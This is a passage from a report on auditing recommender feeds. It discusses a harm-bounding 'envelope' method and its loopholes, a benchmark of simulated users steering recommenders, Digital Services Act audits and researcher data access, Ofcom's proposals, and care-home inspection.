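Here α is the lowest envelope score of any harmful post, and η is an upper bound on the harm that errors in the auditor's labels could hide. In the example, α is 0.85 and the labels are correct by construction, so a platform that just meets the limit shows at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 24%, harmful material. If α were 0.90 and η were 0.18, it could show up to about 40%.

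Both quantities can make the guarantee useless. If the software barely recognizes one kind of harm and gives every version of it at most 0.05, the ceiling is 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, or 400%. The platform can also exploit label errors. If auditors correctly label 99 of 100 versions, the average error is only 1%, but the platform could show everyone the mislabeled one. Burnat and Davidson therefore want auditors to check each version separately, with at least three people judging it. At a minute per judgment, a post with 20 versions would take about an hour of work in total.

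The guarantee also holds only if the auditor sees everything the platform shows, the rules stay fixed and the list of versions is complete. It doesn't cover a platform that invents new disguises, lobbies for weaker rules or corrupts the scoring software. Burnat and Davidson tested the method on invented catalogs and on one with made-up scores whose categories came from a public set of hate-speech examples, but not on a working platform. In 500 random catalogs, the envelope cut the harmful share from 100% to 11.6% on average. It also cut the platform's engagement by about 23%, so platforms would have a reason to resist it.

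Even a perfect version would certify only what people see, not how it changes them. The idea may still be useful, by analogy, for stability objectives. For example, a care home could lower its count of disturbances by logging a shout as "routine contact". An auditor who applied the envelope would list all the labels staff use for a shout and count every shout under the most serious one.

### Can users redirect a feed?

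An audit can also test whether people can correct a system that has misjudged or changed them. *Can We Steer the Black-Box* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, CtrlBench-Rec. Its test users are programs run by a language model. They click on an item in a list of recommendations, get a new list, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. They have three tasks: find as many items as possible from a chosen category, shift the recommendations toward a chosen mix of interests, and get away from the most popular items.

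The benchmark starts with 100 of these programs, groups those that behave alike, and merges each group into one program that combines what its members learned. The resulting 26 then tested five recommendation models on catalogs of films and toys. The table gives the share of target films found after 20 rounds, next to the results for programs that clicked at random:

| Recommendation model | 26 trained programs | 26 random programs | 100 random programs |
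|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 3.7% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| SASRec | 9.0% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 12.1% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| BGE | 27.4% | 23.4% | 43.3% |

Deliberate clicking worked better than the same amount of random clicking, but usually not by much. In a longer test of 200 rounds, the best method leveled off at about 55% of the target items. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the recommender couldn't reliably connect users to nearly half of what they were looking for.

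The results for interests are more encouraging. When a program with an established pattern of clicks switched to different content, the recommendations hardly changed at first, then shifted decisively around the ninth round. A person who knew this might persist instead of giving up after five clicks and concluding that the feed could not be changed.

However, coverage is a questionable measure of control. The programs found 6.8% of film noir titles and 6.4% of romances, and Zhou and colleagues treat both genres as hard to reach. But those percentages amount to about 3 of the catalog's 44 film noir titles and 30 of its 471 romances. Someone who asked for romances and got 30 would probably be satisfied.

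The benchmark also tests guidance through clicks, signals that recommenders already follow, and it uses models running offline. It doesn't test a "not interested" button, which the European Commission found stopped working after a while on TikTok. An auditor could adapt the method by having accounts press the button on one subject and measuring how much of that subject they get each day for the next month. If the button doesn't keep working, users have lost one way to resist steering, though this doesn't prove that the feed is steering them.

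### Risk reports and audits under the Digital Services Act

Most of the six steps require data or cooperation from the operator. The law gives some outsiders a right to part of it:

| Legal route | Who gets access | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The platform assesses itself and reports to the European Commission | Known risks, and the platform's measures against them |
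| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor that the platform hires | Documents, systems and interviews with staff |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Internal data, possibly including experiments |
| Ofcom's proposals in the UK | The platform, which would collect the data itself | Safety measurements from tests of recommenders |
| Care inspection | The care regulator | Residents, staff and records |

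The three EU routes apply only to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, so they don't cover smaller companion apps. About 25 services qualify, now including ChatGPT, which regulators classified as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services.

Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed how platforms' risk reports under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act cover public debate. They found that the reports listed many measures but gave no baselines and no analysis of what would have happened without the measures. Without a baseline, even an honest report can't show whether a platform has reduced a risk. The groups judged recommender systems the hardest part to assess.

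The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, tell platforms to present their recommender options equally and not to nudge people toward the one based on profiling. Auditors could compare people who chose the other feed, and so are partly outside the system, with those who didn't, although the two groups would differ in other ways. The guidelines also tell platforms to stop collecting data to profile people who chose the other feed, which protects their privacy but means that auditors may need to survey them.

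Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, and 19 companies published the first reports at the end of 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These methods can establish that a control existed and worked on the day of the check. That finding is less likely to remain true for a recommender than for a ledger, because a recommender changes as it learns from its users.

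Relying on a platform's own information is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed this error. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding simulated users, which would catch such errors but not a change in what real users want.

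Other reviewers also found the first audits weak. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or assess wider risks, especially those from recommenders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found the audits of recommenders impossible to compare because platforms and auditors had each developed their own definitions. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on all 19 companies and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures.

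The second round looks better on paper. According to KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But this number has the same ambiguity as the alert count:

negative opinions = breaches × chance that the auditor finds a breach × chance that the auditor reports it as one

Better compliance would lower the first factor, and a more cautious auditor would lower the last. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which gives them some influence over the other two factors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that after FTI Consulting gave X a relatively critical first audit, X hired a different firm, BDO, for its next audit. One replacement can't explain a trend across the industry, and X may have had other reasons. Still, auditors can see that they may lose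 a client if they give a critical opinion. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fee.

### Researchers' access to internal data

Article 40 is the best route for studying steering because it lets outside researchers request non-public data. Platforms constantly run experiments on their users, and researchers asked for access to data from these experiments when the EU was drafting the detailed rules. This data could give outsiders the comparison group they lack, such as the users from whom TikTok withheld its safety changes.

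The system for giving vetted researchers access to Big Tech data opened in October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi draw lessons for other early applicants from their own rejected request. By May 19, there were 49 applications, all still under assessment (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An official confirmed that nobody had yet obtained data but said the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

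*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that no application for platform data under the Act had been approved by mid-September. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests and meet strict data security standards. Their project must concern a risk to the EU as a whole, and they must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogs that platforms publish for them are superficial.

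Some of this caution has a purpose. Records that reveal what made a person anxious or kept them awake are sensitive, and a leak would harm the people the research is supposed to protect. But the process takes a year or more and feeds change every few weeks, so the recommender researchers asked about may no longer exist by the time they get the data.

Researchers can get public data faster by applying to the platforms directly, though the outcome depends heavily on the company. Another set of notes by Bruns cites a tracker in which researchers report their own results, where X had rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three-quarters. The Commission has enforced this part of the law and fined X. Public data can show what people post and share, but not what the feed showed them or what they would have seen under a different ranking.

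### Ofcom's proposals and care inspectors

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety measurements while they test new or existing recommenders. Burnat and Davidson, who describe the 2025 consultation, note that Ofcom also identified users' gaming of recommenders as a major risk. That risk did not include platforms manipulating the measurements. If platforms run the tests with random assignment, the proposal would produce the right kind of comparison, but the platforms would still choose the measures and hold the results.

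Independent researchers in the UK have few ways to check such results. A government-funded taskforce concluded in September 2026 that they still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta has agreed, subject to a court's approval, to set default time limits for American teenagers and restrict their use at night, and the UK government expects similar protections for British users. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, asks who outside the company will be able to check whether these measures work (2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

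Care inspectors, unlike platform auditors, can go and see the people concerned. CQC's inspectors can enter English care homes without notice and demand records. They can also observe residents who can't describe their own care, using a structured method called the Short Observational Framework for Inspection to record people's mood, what they are doing and how staff treat them. This comes close to the independent measure of need that the invented home lacked. In the US, nursing home inspections helped expose the false schizophrenia diagnoses.

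But an inspection lasts a few days at most and may not happen again for years. An inspector who meets a silent resident cannot know how often that person used to call unless the home kept a record from before it installed the monitor. Inspectors regulate the home, not the supplier, which holds the training data and knows what the software rewards. Researchers have no equivalent of Article 40 for the makers of care sensors, whose products have far fewer than 45 million users.

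A care provider buying the system is in a better position because, before signing a contract, it can insist on seeing the system's objective, keeping the raw logs and letting an outside team choose the order in which its homes get the system. It can also have someone record how often residents call, and why, in the weeks before the first sensor is installed.
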